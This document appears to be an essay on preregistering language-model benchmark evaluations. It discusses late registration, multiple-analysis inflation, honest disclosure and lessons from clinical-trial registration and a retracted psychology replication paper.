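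The missing hashes probably did not change any of the numbers. Gringras and Cochran disclosed departures from plan that could matter more, and kept their main conclusions with caveats. Readers can therefore learn little from the word "preregistered" in a title until they have compared the plan with what happened.

Xu and Chen also turned an exploratory comparison into a registered test. In their second study, an automated harness search raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, but the result was no better than always giving the most common answer. They hadn't registered that comparison, so they called it descriptive. They then registered it as a hypothesis for their third study, which used other benchmarks and models. In that study, the harnesses found by the search did beat the constant answer on FPB, a test of sentiment in financial news.

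Registration can't fix faulty software. Xu and Chen's project began with an apparent improvement that held up on new questions. Audits later found that the program had been sending the model the reference answer to each question as part of the conversation. When Xu and Chen deliberately added defects to their software, repeating the test with the same software reproduced the false result in 9 of 20 cases. Registering the plan would not have prevented the leaked answers, but an outsider might notice them in run files that include the full prompts.

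### Does language-model research need preregistration?

Horton, Filippas and Manning think preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive, but see little benefit when one costs a dollar. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because low cost makes it easy to try many variations without reporting them. Reanalysing published studies also costs very little, and researchers who do it now widely support registering their plans because they have so many choices about which studies to include.

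A related objection is that releasing code is enough, because anyone with doubts can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the final version, not the ones before it. The objection has some force for an open-weight model with a complete release, where a sceptic could try twenty other prompts in an afternoon. It is much weaker for hosted models, since most of the studies Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat didn't run at all.

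Other critics worry that plans discourage unexpected discoveries, or that any single registered set-up is arbitrary. Researchers can address the first concern simply by reporting the discovery as exploratory and testing it again. The second is harder to address, because a well-registered result for one prompt may not hold for the next ten. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of prompts and models, along with a rule for combining the results. Thomas and colleagues warn that robustness checks without such a commitment are open to the same selection as the original result. Registering the whole set takes more resources, and Vaccaro concedes that a plan may also oblige researchers to report analyses they later consider poor.

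Vaccaro sees less freedom in ordinary benchmarking because the questions and metrics are fixed. That seems too optimistic, given how much the extraction rule alone changed Verma's GSM8K scores. The benchmark's questions don't determine which rule to use.

Neither Vaccaro nor Thomas and colleagues measured whether registered studies of language models hold up better than unregistered ones, so the case for registration rests mainly on how easy it is to abuse an unregistered evaluation. That case is weakest for a routine score from a standard harness with default settings, where other people made most of the choices before the run. It is much stronger when the evaluators wrote the questions and prompts themselves and stand to gain from a particular result.

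## What a registration written after data collection can show

A plan can be independent of the results only if its author doesn't yet know them. Evaluators who register after collecting data may know everything about their results or almost nothing, so a reader first needs to find out what they had seen when they registered.

### What the evaluator knew when filing

The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* lists four situations in which researchers can preregister. The data may not exist yet. They may exist but not have been observed by any human, like museum specimens nobody has measured. Other people may have seen them, but not the researchers or their collaborators. Or the researchers may have the data but not have analysed them in any way related to the plan. Once data exist, the researchers have to explain why nothing already known about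 them could have shaped the plan. The Center says that standards for doing this effectively "do not yet exist".

None of the four covers a plan filed after analysis, and the Center for Open Science defines analysis broadly. Its *Preregistration plan not prison* counts calculating summary statistics as analysis, and its *Choosing the Right Preregistration Template* (2025) counts even looking at them. Seeing the total score on a benchmark therefore counts as analysis.

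| State of the data at filing | In a model evaluation | What the plan can still protect |
|---|---|---|
| Not collected | Nobody has called the model | Every choice, unless earlier private runs shaped it |
| Collected, seen by nobody | The harness saved the replies without scoring them, and nobody has opened the file | Extraction rule, exclusions, metric and comparison |
| Seen by others | Another team has released run files that the evaluator hasn't opened | The same, if the evaluator hasn't read that team's results |
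| Accessed, not analysed | The evaluator has read some replies to check the harness | Metric and comparison, and the extraction rule in part |
| Analysed | The evaluator has seen a score | Analyses that the score doesn't give away, and the next run |

A plan is still worth filing if the replies exist but haven't been graded. It can't show that the evaluator chose the prompt and settings without trying others, but it can commit the evaluator to a procedure for everything done to the replies afterwards. It is difficult to avoid learning about the results before filing. Harnesses usually grade the replies and print a total at the end, so the evaluator has to turn scoring off before the run. Reading a few dozen replies may also be enough to guess which extraction rule will favour which model.

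The case is harder when the evaluator has grades for two models but hasn't tested the difference. Suppose a harness has printed 71.0% for one model and 68.5% for the other. The evaluator already knows which model leads and by how much, so it is too late to preregister a comparison of the totals. They may still know nothing about how the models compare on the longest questions, in which case they could preregister that analysis. It therefore makes sense to state separately for each analysis what the evaluator already knew.

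If an evaluator writes the plan after testing one model but before testing the others, the plan precedes the data only for the later models, so their results should be reported separately from the first model's. Even the later models may not be fully independent tests. The Center warns researchers who follow the same people for years that each round of data will correlate strongly with the last, and results from successive models by one developer may be correlated too. It suggests bringing in a colleague who hasn't seen any earlier results. In an evaluation, that colleague could write the plan for the remaining models from the items and prompts alone.

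The categories don't cover what an evaluator can learn from published scores on public benchmarks. Someone about to test a well-known model on MMLU has no data yet, but can tell roughly what to expect from those scores. A good disclosure should mention them too.

### What OSF accepts

OSF's standard preregistration form accepts a plan filed after analysis. The version in *OSF Prereg* (Bowman, DeHaven and colleagues, 2016) has five options for existing data. Four match the Center's list, and the fifth is "Registration following analysis of the data", for authors who have already analysed some of the relevant data. An optional field lets authors describe how they avoided learning about patterns in the data. An author can therefore choose the fifth option honestly and still end up with a document that has "preregistration" in its heading but doesn't meet the Center's own definition, so readers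 have to open the document and check which option was chosen.

Nobody at OSF checks that answer. OSF's help page *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's* calls registration a "non-moderated service", and the system automatically approves a submission after 48 hours if its authors don't respond. The Center for Open Science did review plans for its *Preregistration Challenge*, a contest with $1,000 prizes, but authors whose plans failed the review could still register them on OSF.

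The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, a short form, discourages authors from answering "Yes" when asked whether any data exist. They can instead choose "It's complicated" and explain why readers may still consider the plan valid.

It is also legitimate to register finished work if it is labeled as finished. *Select a Registration Template*, OSF's guide to its forms, suggests the Open-Ended Registration for a completed project. It also lists a "Post-Completion" version of the Replication Recipe, a set of questions about a replication study and its outcome. Someone who has already rerun a benchmark could use that form without implying that they predicted anything.

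Some journals mark late plans on the published article. Authors who preregistered can get a badge, and John Benjamins' *Open Practices Disclosure*, the publisher's form for badge applicants, describes an extra notation, DE ("Data Exist"), for plans registered after the outcomes existed but before the authors analysed them. DE therefore covers the three middle rows of the table but not the last. A plan filed after analysis has no notation because it isn't supposed to earn the badge.

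The wording leaves some room for error. John Benjamins asks authors whether they registered before examining the data or observing the outcomes, and those who answer "no" get DE. Authors who had finished the whole analysis would also have to answer "no", and only their written explanation would alert the editor. The Association for Psychological Science's *Open Practice Badges* applies DE to plans registered "prior to observation of outcomes", which is also true of a plan filed before any data existed. Both badges depend on self-report, so a reader who sees DE has only the authors' word that they hadn't analysed the data.

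### What a late registration does provide

A registration filed after the results can preserve a study's outputs as well as its plan. The Center for Open Science's *Generalized Systematic Review Template Joins OSF Registries* describes registration as archiving a study's design and outputs, such as data or code, so that they can't change and remain publicly available. An evaluator can deposit the item bank, prompts, run files and scoring code, and cite that exact copy in the paper. OSF's *Open-Ended Registration* form accepts a summary and up to five files, totaling at most 5 GB. Most benchmark releases would fit if the evaluator compressed them into a few archives.

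Because the copy is frozen, the evaluator can't quietly replace the scoring code later and claim that it was always like that. If a critic points out that the extraction rule misses answers written in words, the evaluator can still publish a correction. OSF lets authors update a registration, but keeps the earlier versions and a record of what changed. Authors can also hide a registration for up to four years or withdraw it, though withdrawing it leaves a public notice.

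The most valuable part of a late registration may be the plan for the next run. For example, a registration written after a March run can still fix the extraction rule, the treatment of timeouts, the number of items and the statistical test for a run in June. The June run can then confirm or contradict the March findings, provided the evaluator commits to running the plan as written and publishing the result whatever it is.

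### Twenty analyses and one plan

A late registration can't show that the evaluator chose the analysis without knowing its result. Suppose two models are equally good at arithmetic, and an evaluator compares them in 20 ways by varying the extraction rule, the exclusions, the metric and the subset of questions. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

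After running 20 analyses, the evaluator chooses one and registers this plan: "We will compare the models on questions with at least three steps, exclude refusals, take the last number in each reply, and use a two-sided paired test at the 5% level." An evaluator who had never seen a reply could have written the same plan. The wording is specific, the test is suitable and the registry's date is genuine, but the evaluator never reports the other 19 analyses.

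Overlap between analyses of the same replies lowers the 64%. The reduction is easy to calculate if the test statistics are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between analyses | Chance of at least one false positive in 20 | Equivalent number of independent analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 3 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

Two extraction rules that extract the same answer from most replies will give highly correlated results. Results from different subsets of questions, or from new prompts that produce new replies, will be closer to independent. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the false-positive rate is about three times the 5% that readers expect.

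Picking a result from many analyses weakens the evidence more than these percentages suggest. Suppose a planned test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the difference is real as if it isn't. If the evaluator instead picked the result from 20 independent analyses, at least one would be significant 64% of the time without a real difference and at most 100% of the time with one, so the ratio would be no higher than about 1.6.

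Readers often don't know which of these happened. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that the evaluator picked the best of 20 should use a weighted average:

(0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.64) ≈ 7.5.

That small suspicion cuts the strength of the evidence by more than half. At even odds, the ratio falls to 2.6. An honest evaluator who registers late without explaining what they knew therefore loses most of the credit for planning the analysis.

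### Does the date matter if the reasoning is open?

Rubin (2020) disputes that the date of a prediction matters. *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* reviews 17 supposed benefits of preregistration and concludes that it adds nothing if the study is open enough in other ways. Preregistration provides "historical transparency", which lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned. Rubin thinks readers need "contemporary transparency" instead, which means clear reasons for the analysis, public data and code, and evidence that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses.

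In Rubin's example, a researcher finds that people's mood improved after a week of eating apples. The researcher reasons only afterward that apples contain vitamin C, that vitamin C improves mood, and that apples should therefore improve mood. Both premises come from earlier work. Readers can judge how plausible those premises make the hypothesis, and then take the new result into account, without knowing when the researcher thought of the hypothesis.

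This argument works best when existing knowledge clearly favours one prediction, which it seldom does for benchmark scores. If a compressed model gets worse at programming, an evaluator can explain that code requires exact symbols, or, if it improves, that code is repetitive and survives compression well. Rubin expects readers to notice poor theorising, but both explanations sound plausible, and readers would see only the one that matched the result.

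Rubin also argues that hidden tests are a problem only when several of them bear on the same claim. Rubin's example is a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one only for green. Rubin says they can't hide the other 19 tests and then claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne. Similarly, 20 ways of testing whether one model beats another are 20 tests of a single claim, so the evaluator in the earlier example would be at fault by Rubin's standard too.

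Rubin proposes publishing the data and materials, which would show that there were 20 colours. Evaluators can partly do the same by releasing the run file, so that anyone can try 20 extraction rules and see which ones support the claim. But the file doesn't show which prompts the evaluator dropped, so open files can replace registration before data collection for choices about scoring but not for choices about which replies to generate.

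Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a test is only as informative as the match between its statistical model and the theory behind it. Registering a plan does little to improve a poor match, and they see little reason to think it will lead researchers to better theories. An early plan can also commit researchers to a bad measure. If someone had preregistered LegalBench's official tax scorer, which deletes decimal points, the scores would have counted as confirmatory even though they were wrong.

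The registration date still matters despite their objection. Most comparisons between models have no theory precise enough to allow only one sensible analysis, so the evaluator can choose among many, and readers have more reason to ask whether the choice came before the results. If a theory did allow only one, it would hardly matter when the evaluator wrote the analysis down.

### Prediction and accommodation

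Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the nineteenth century. They call it "prediction" when a theory correctly anticipates evidence, and "accommodation" when someone builds the theory to fit evidence they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who gave successful predictions special weight, and John Stuart Mill, who thought they impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later suggested that the timing of a prediction adds no support in itself, and that predictions look stronger because people who make them usually have some other reason to believe the theory.

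Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the view, held by some philosophers, that a theory gets no support from data its author used to build it. An urn holds an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion among those drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them.

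An ordinary benchmark score does not depend on a prediction. If a model answers 284 of 400 randomly chosen questions correctly, the evaluator can estimate its accuracy on similar questions at 71%, give or take about 4.4 percentage points. The registration date matters little when the claim is one score and there was only one reasonable way to calculate it, but it matters much more when the evaluator could have chosen which of several scores to report.

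Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports giving more weight to predictions made before the results are known. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and says that the next flip will be heads. Another person correctly predicts all 99 flips in advance and also says that the next will be heads. Both people have given the same list, but most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the next flip, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

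In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi uses Maher's argument to defend preregistration. To judge whether a researcher's method is reliable, readers need to know how often it fails as well as how often it succeeds. They can get that record from plans registered in advance, but not from plans filed after successful results. Readers who look only at papers will still see an incomplete record. Choi cites an estimate that nearly half of the preregistrations on OSF remain unpublished.

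Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation is a problem only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting, that is, adjusting a theory to accidents of one dataset. This distinction helps in judging choices made after data collection. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 replies by hand, without knowing which model wrote them, and keeps the extraction rule that agrees best with that reading. This uses the data but doesn't deliberately favor either model. An evaluator who instead keeps the rule that produces the largest gap between the models is much more likely to exploit chance. The date of registration can't distinguish these two choices, so evaluators need to report how they chose the rule.

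Strictly speaking, what matters is whether the evaluator used the results to form the plan. Choi points out that astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, but scientists still counted it as strong evidence for the theory because he hadn't used it to construct the theory. An evaluator could likewise write an honest plan in a notebook, without using the results, and register it a month late.

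Outsiders can't see whether that happened. In answers to workshop participants, the Center for Open Science says that readers of a plan for existing data cannot know how much its authors already knew. A reliable date before the first run answers the question for that run, so the date is useful even if it has no importance of its own. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data she already had. A natural objection is that she is "pretending to more epistemic warrant than she has", and it applies equally to an evaluator who calls a late registration a preregistration.

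### What works better after the fact

An evaluator who has already seen the results can do several things that help readers more than a late plan. The easiest is to release every run, including those with abandoned prompts, and list them in order. Readers have to trust that the list is complete, as they do with the pilot history in Vaccaro's template.

The evaluator can also report the result under every defensible analysis, which researchers call a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. In the table, model A comes from the earlier example of 400 arithmetic questions. Model B is an invented comparison model with 287 right answers, two timeouts and one correct answer that the extraction rule misses because it is written in words.

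| Timeouts | Answers in words | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | Missed | 71.0% | 71.8% | −0.8 |
| Dropped | Missed | 73.2% | 72.1% | +1.1 |
| Count as wrong | Accepted | 73.5% | 72.0% | +1.5 |
| Dropped | Accepted | 75.8% | 72.4% | +3.4 |

A plan written after data collection that named only the last row would report a 3.4-point lead for model A. The full table shows that model A's lead depends on how the evaluator treats a few replies. The table doesn't show that model A has a three-in-four chance of being better, because the rows share nearly all their data and aren't equally reasonable. Accepting correct answers written in words is easy to defend, so the bottom two rows deserve more weight.

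van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Preregistration of secondary data analysis*, warn that researchers can still cherry-pick which analyses to include in such a table, and that weighting the results without bias is difficult. When it is too late to register the set of analyses, the evaluator can release the scoring code in a form that lets readers add rows of their own.

Held-back items provide a real test. The Center suggests splitting the data at random, exploring one part, registering anything interesting, and testing it on the other part. In the earlier example, 20 independent analyses had a 64% chance of producing a false finding. If the evaluator registers that finding and tests it on unseen items, it has a 5% chance of passing again, so the chance of a false finding passing both stages is about 3%.

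The second half must be unseen. An evaluator who has already graded all 400 items can't create a held-back set by splitting the file afterwards, because the full result has influenced their choice. They need new items. Each half also gives a less precise estimate than the full set. If two models differ on 12.5% of items, the paired standard error for the gap between their scores is about 1.8 percentage points with 400 items and 2.5 with 200.

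Fresh data can come from new items or, as in the protocol that Thomas and colleagues tested, from a new model. New items are the better choice for a claim about one particular model.

If none of this is possible, the evaluator should present the finding as exploratory. FORRT's *Secondary Data Preregistration*, an entry in a directory of teaching resources, gives similar advice to researchers who did not hide the summary statistics from themselves or hold data back. The label needn't make a finding less interesting. Singh's audit of compressed models mostly followed a registered plan, but it also included a small exploratory study in which a new extraction rule raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% without any change in its replies. This increase is larger than every compression effect in the paper, but Singh points out that it comes from one model and one task.

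### Wording for an honest disclosure

A disclosure should let readers work out what each author knew on the filing date. The template by van den Akker and colleagues has a question about when each author downloaded and first accessed the data, since one may have studied the results while another hadn't seen them. An evaluator who registered after comparing two models could write:

> We filed this registration on 12 November 2026, after running and scoring both models. Between 3 and 9 November we ran the benchmark four times, using two prompts, and attach all four run files. Author A calculated the scores. Author B saw the totals on 10 November, before helping to write this document. We compared the models in 20 ways and report all 20. We chose the last-number rule for our main analysis after seeing that it gave the largest difference. We consider every result from these runs exploratory.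 The plan in section 3 applies to our next run, which will use 400 new items that we have not yet shown to either model. We will publish that result whatever it is.

The admission about the last-number rule is probably the hardest sentence to write, and readers learn the most from it. Singh's paper similarly lists the decisions that changed the audit's main figures and the direction of each change.

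If the evaluator had collected the replies but not graded them, a shorter version is enough:

> We filed this plan after collecting the replies and before grading any of them. Author A had read about 30 replies while testing the harness, but nobody had calculated a score.

Evaluators who register a study after collecting the data should avoid writing only that they "registered the study on OSF", because most readers will assume that they registered it before collecting the data.

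### Checking a plan that may be late

A reader who suspects that a plan came after the results can look for several signs.

- Compare the registry's date with the earliest model call in the run files, including test runs. Use the date of the version that contains the analysis, because authors may have added it in a later update.
- Find the answer about existing data. On OSF's form, look for the fifth option and for an empty explanation field.
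- Look for details that the authors could have learned only from the results, such as the exact number of timeouts or a special rule for an odd reply that appears in the outputs. Some of these may have an innocent source, such as a pilot.
- Check whether the plan mentions a model or software version that came out after its supposed date.
- Search the registry for other plans by the same authors. John Benjamins refuses the badge if a study has additional registrations without a strong justification.
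- Rescore the replies with other reasonable rules. If the claim holds under most of them, the date of the plan matters less. If it holds only under the registered one, the date matters a great deal.
- Look for gaps in the run numbers or the code history, which may point to unreleased runs.
- Ask the authors what they had seen when they filed and how many analyses they had tried. If they can't answer, treat the result as exploratory and look for a test on new items.

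## How other sciences judge late registration and released materials

Clinical trials have the longest record of late registration. Since July 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has required researchers to register a trial before the first participant enrols if they want to publish it in a member journal. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, explain the problems behind the rule. Researchers often leave trials with disappointing results unpublished. In the trials they do publish, they sometimes change the main outcome or report only the statistically significant outcomes. Registering a trial before enrolment records that it exists and what it is supposed to measure.

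The anti-inflammatory drug rofecoxib shows why complete trial reporting matters. According to Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, there was evidence as early as 2000 that it raised the risk of heart attack. The main trial publication left out findings on cardiovascular safety, and the drug stayed on the market until 2004.

### How often trials register late

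Harriman and Patel checked 108 trials that the BMC series of medical journals published in 2013. Only 33 were registered before enrolment began. Another 72 were registered late, and Harriman and Patel found no registration for the remaining three. Six of the late trials were registered after the paper was submitted, probably because an editor asked for it. For the other 66, the median delay was 356 days.

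Other studies give very different rates. Trinquart and colleagues combined 24 earlier studies of randomised trials and estimated that about 20% of published trials had been registered on time. They report that they didn't register a protocol for their own review. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) covers trials in ten leading journals of US medical societies. *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* (Lindsley, Fusco and colleagues, 2022) covers trials from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence.

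| Study | Registered trials | Delay still counted as on time | Registered late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriman and Patel | 105 | None | 69% |
| Trinquart and colleagues | 2,588 | Varied | 65% |
| Lindsley and colleagues | 368 | One month | 63% |
| Gopal and colleagues | 439 | 30 days | 23% |

The allowed delay explains little of the gap, since allowing 30 days in the BMC sample would lower its rate of late registration only from 69% to 58%. The choice of journals probably matters more. All ten of the society journals required registration, whereas the BMC journals had always been willing to consider late-registered trials and may have attracted more of them.

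### Start dates that move

A registry can show that researchers registered a trial late only if the recorded start date is correct, and the researchers supply that date and can change it. Suppose they start a trial in March and register it in June. If they later change the recorded start date to July, the trial will appear to have been registered on time.

Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, examined 11,908 trials registered in 2015 on ClinicalTrials.gov, the large US registry. They found 235 (2.0%) that were registered late but looked prospectively registered five years later because their recorded start dates had been changed. In 67% of these, the change came after the trial was complete, when the researchers should long have known when it began. Among other late-registered trials with a changed start date, only 9.4%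 had their latest change after completion.

Holst and Carlisle found published results for 113 of the 235 trials. None of these papers mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the trial had registered prospectively. Some changes may have corrected honest mistakes, and Holst and Carlisle have no evidence of intent. The practice was rarer than the 5% they had predicted, but they estimate that almost 4% of the trials that appear to have registered on time in 2015 registered late.

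They could detect this because the registry keeps every earlier version of an entry. The current page doesn't show the change, and trials averaged six or seven versions each, so they wrote software to download the full histories.

### Are late-registered trials less reliable?

Lindsley and colleagues compared the risk of bias in 135 trials that registered on time and 233 that registered late, using existing ratings by Cochrane reviewers. The trials that registered on time more often concealed which treatment the next participant would get, hid treatment assignments from participants and staff, and hid them from the people measuring outcomes.

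Registering early doesn't hide a treatment from anyone, so the date can't have caused these differences directly. More likely, well-organised teams both register on time and run better trials, so early registration seems to be a sign of a careful team. It should most directly reduce selective reporting, but the difference there was too uncertain to show whether it does.

Gopal and colleagues asked whether late-registered trials report more favourable results. They identified trials registered after the first participants' main outcome was due to be measured, when the researchers could already have seen some results. One trial, registered 39 months after it began, measured the size of nasal polyps after two weeks of treatment.

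Gopal and colleagues combined the late-registered trials with the unregistered ones and found favourable results in 73 of 96 (76%), compared with 206 of 321 (64%) for trials that registered before any outcome was due. The p-value was 0.03, which missed the threshold of 0.006 they had set to account for many comparisons. They also report the unregistered trials separately, so readers can calculate the results for the late-registered ones by subtraction.

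| When the trial registered | Favourable results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before any main outcome was due | 206 of 321 | 64% |
| After the first outcomes were due | 42 of 61 | 69% |
| Never | 31 of 35 | 89% |

Most of the difference comes from the trials that never registered. The late-registered trials were only about 5 points more favourable than those registered earlier, with a 95% interval from about 8 points less favourable to 17 points more. That interval is too wide to rule out either a substantial bias or no bias.

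The 89% needs some caution too, because unregistered trials were more often small and non-randomised, and such trials reported more favourable results in the sample as a whole. The study also covers only published trials, so it can't show how many trials with disappointing results went unpublished, which is the problem that registration was mainly supposed to solve.

### Why editors still publish late-registered trials

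Harriman and Patel give arguments for and against publishing trials that were registered late. Publishing them weakens the incentive to register on time, and a late entry can't show whether the researchers changed the main outcome during the trial. But the participants gave their time and accepted risks on the understanding that the results might help future patients. If a journal rejects the paper because of its registration date, the results may never be published, which would add to the publication bias that the registration rule was meant to reduce.

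Editors could limit exceptions to researchers who didn't know about the rule, but they have no way to check who knew. Harriman and Patel suggest that journals could instead print the registration date, mark the trial as "retrospectively registered", or publish the authors' explanation. Readers can then decide how much the delay matters. Authors seldom volunteer this information. Gopal and colleagues found 99 late-registered trials, and authors acknowledged the delay in the paper for only one of them.

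Late registration is better than none, because it leaves a public record of the trial even if every journal rejects the paper. It may also help people who later assess the evidence. Cochrane reviewers couldn't judge the risk of selective reporting in 44% of the unregistered trials that Lindsley and colleagues studied, compared with 17% of the registered ones, most of which had registered late. Registered trials tend to have better reports in general, so the registry entries may not explain the whole difference.

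### A retraction in psychology

A registration can also be early and genuine but cover the wrong analysis. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) described six years of work in which four laboratories made 16 new discoveries and repeated one another's experiments. It reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited practices such as preregistration, large samples and open materials. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* presented the result as evidence that research on complex social behaviour could meet high standards. The Center's executive director co-wrote the paper.

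Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, compared the paper with its registered plan. The plan was to study the "decline effect", the idea that investigating a phenomenon could itself make its effect smaller in later studies. The project found no support for this idea, and the paper put most of those results in its supplement. Its main result was the replication rate, which was based on measures and analyses that weren't in the plan, although the paper said they were preregistered.

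In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the dispute at the journal's request. The paper claimed that the pilot studies had been preregistered too, but she could find plans for only a handful. In some passages the paper counted effects from the pilots as the original discoveries, and in others it counted effects from the later confirmatory studies, so it was hard to tell what the 86% should be compared with.

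The journal warned readers about the criticisms on 11 December 2023 and retracted the paper on 24 September 2024, according to UNSW Business School's *Retracted by Nature Human Behavior* (2024). The retraction notice said that the analyses behind the title's claim had not been preregistered, although the paper stated that they had. It also cited incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

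The authors replied, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). They also posted plans for a new submission. Under Hullman's article, a commenter who writes as one of the critics disputed their account, saying that the problem went well beyond an embarrassing mistake and that the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper on the original question.

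Another commenter objected that weak causal claims and missing preregistrations are common in published research, and that journals rarely retract papers for them. That is a fair point about consistency, but this paper also made a specific claim about its own plan that anyone could check against a public document. Readers could have found the problem quickly by comparing the plan's hypotheses with the paper's title, but not by checking only the registration date.

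### PARKing and vague plans

Writing the plan after seeing the results is a different fault, sometimes called PARKing, for "preregistering after the results are known". The name echoes HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers present an exploratory finding as if they had predicted it. PARKing is potentially more misleading because it produces a dated document that seems to prove the prediction came first. It is also harder to count than late registration in medicine, where anyone can compare the start date listed in a trial registry with the registration date. A psychologist's plan may contain only the author's word that data collection hasn't begun.

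Even an honest, early plan may leave many choices open. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored plans on 29 researcher degrees of freedom. For outliers, for example, a plan got no points for not mentioning them, one for mentioning them vaguely, two for defining them precisely and stating how they would be handled, and three for also ruling out any other treatment.

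One study compared 53 registered plans written on a structured form of 26 questions with 53 written on a form that gave little guidance. A randomly chosen structured plan would score higher on limiting later choices than an unstructured one about three times in four, counting ties as half, but neither form ruled out every choice. The two coders who read each plan agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time. If trained readers can't tell how many hypotheses a plan contains, its author can decide later which ones counted.

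Researchers who used the structured form were competing in the Preregistration Challenge, which involved review and cash prizes, so the comparison can't show the effect of the form alone.

A later study of 300 psychology preregistrations had a similar problem. It concluded that many plans contained too little information, especially those on the short AsPredicted form. In *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn (2024) points out that 85% of the OSF plans in the sample came from the same contest, where authors could revise plans that failed the review. The AsPredicted plans came from ordinary published papers. The OSF plans might therefore have scored higher even if the two forms were equally good.

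Simonsohn also thinks the scoring was too strict. The lowest-rated AsPredicted plan got 8 points out of 100, but it stated the hypothesis, the outcome, the two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. It lost credit for omitting details such as whether the test was two-sided, which most psychologists would assume. Simonsohn helped to design AsPredicted and so has a stake in the comparison, but readers can check the argument about the sample. That argument undermines the ranking of the two forms much more than the finding that plans are often vague. The researchers replied that their study made four other contributions that these criticisms don't affect.

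Vague plans are also common in medicine. *Transparency of research practices in cardiovascular literature* examined 106 accessible preregistrations. All of them described the methods, but only 44 included hypotheses and only 27 included an analysis plan, so readers couldn't use most of them to check whether the researchers had chosen the analysis in advance.

### How often papers follow their plans

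Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues cite earlier work by Claesen and others, in which almost all the preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* had undisclosed deviations. The citation appears in *A preregistration of the project 'The effectiveness of preregistration'*, the plan for the study that Simonsohn criticised. In medicine, Gopal and colleagues found that in 109 of 413 registered trials (26%), the published main outcome differed from the one first registered. This was about as common in trials registered on time as in those registered late.

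Simply counting deviations can favor vague plans. If an evaluator writes only "we will compare the models' accuracy", almost any analysis will follow the plan. Van den Akker and colleagues instead gave each part of a plan 0 to 2 points for precision, then multiplied that score by 1 if the paper followed that part and by 0 if it didn't. A part too vague to get any points for precision therefore scores 0, even if the paper appears to follow it. The method still treats trivial and serious deviations alike, so readers have to judge how much each one could have changed the conclusion.

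### Whether shared files give the published numbers

Other sciences also have better evidence than AI evaluation does about how often released materials work. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. They looked for each paper's data, emailed its authors if they couldn't find the data, and had independent analysts repeat the calculations.

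Authors shared their data for only 144 papers (24%), according to the published abstract. For 38 others, the team obtained the original sources and could try to rebuild the dataset. Analysts assessed 143 papers in all. They reproduced 53.6% exactly and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning that effects came within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05.

Success depended heavily on which materials the analysts had. The breakdown below comes from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones.

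| What the analysts had | Papers, roughly | Exact match | At least approximate match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original sources only | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The last row is low because the analysts had to reconstruct choices that the paper may not have described, such as which cases to drop or how to combine variables. Authors who share code may also be more careful in general, so the code may not account for the whole gap between the first two rows.

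Journal policies were also associated with better results. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing or checking policy, and for 66% to 100% in journals with one. Exact matches were also more common in journals with a policy, at 65% to 72% compared with 40%. Miske and colleagues treat this as exploratory. Most of the journals with policies were in economics and political science, so differences between the fields could partly explain the results.

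*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers 110 recent papers from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of these journals also employ a data editor, who checks before publication that the files produce the paper's results. Independent teams reproduced about 85% of the published results. They fixed missing software packages and wrong file paths and didn't count these as failures. Brodeur calls the rate an optimistic upper bound because the sample favours prestigious journals and papers with public data.

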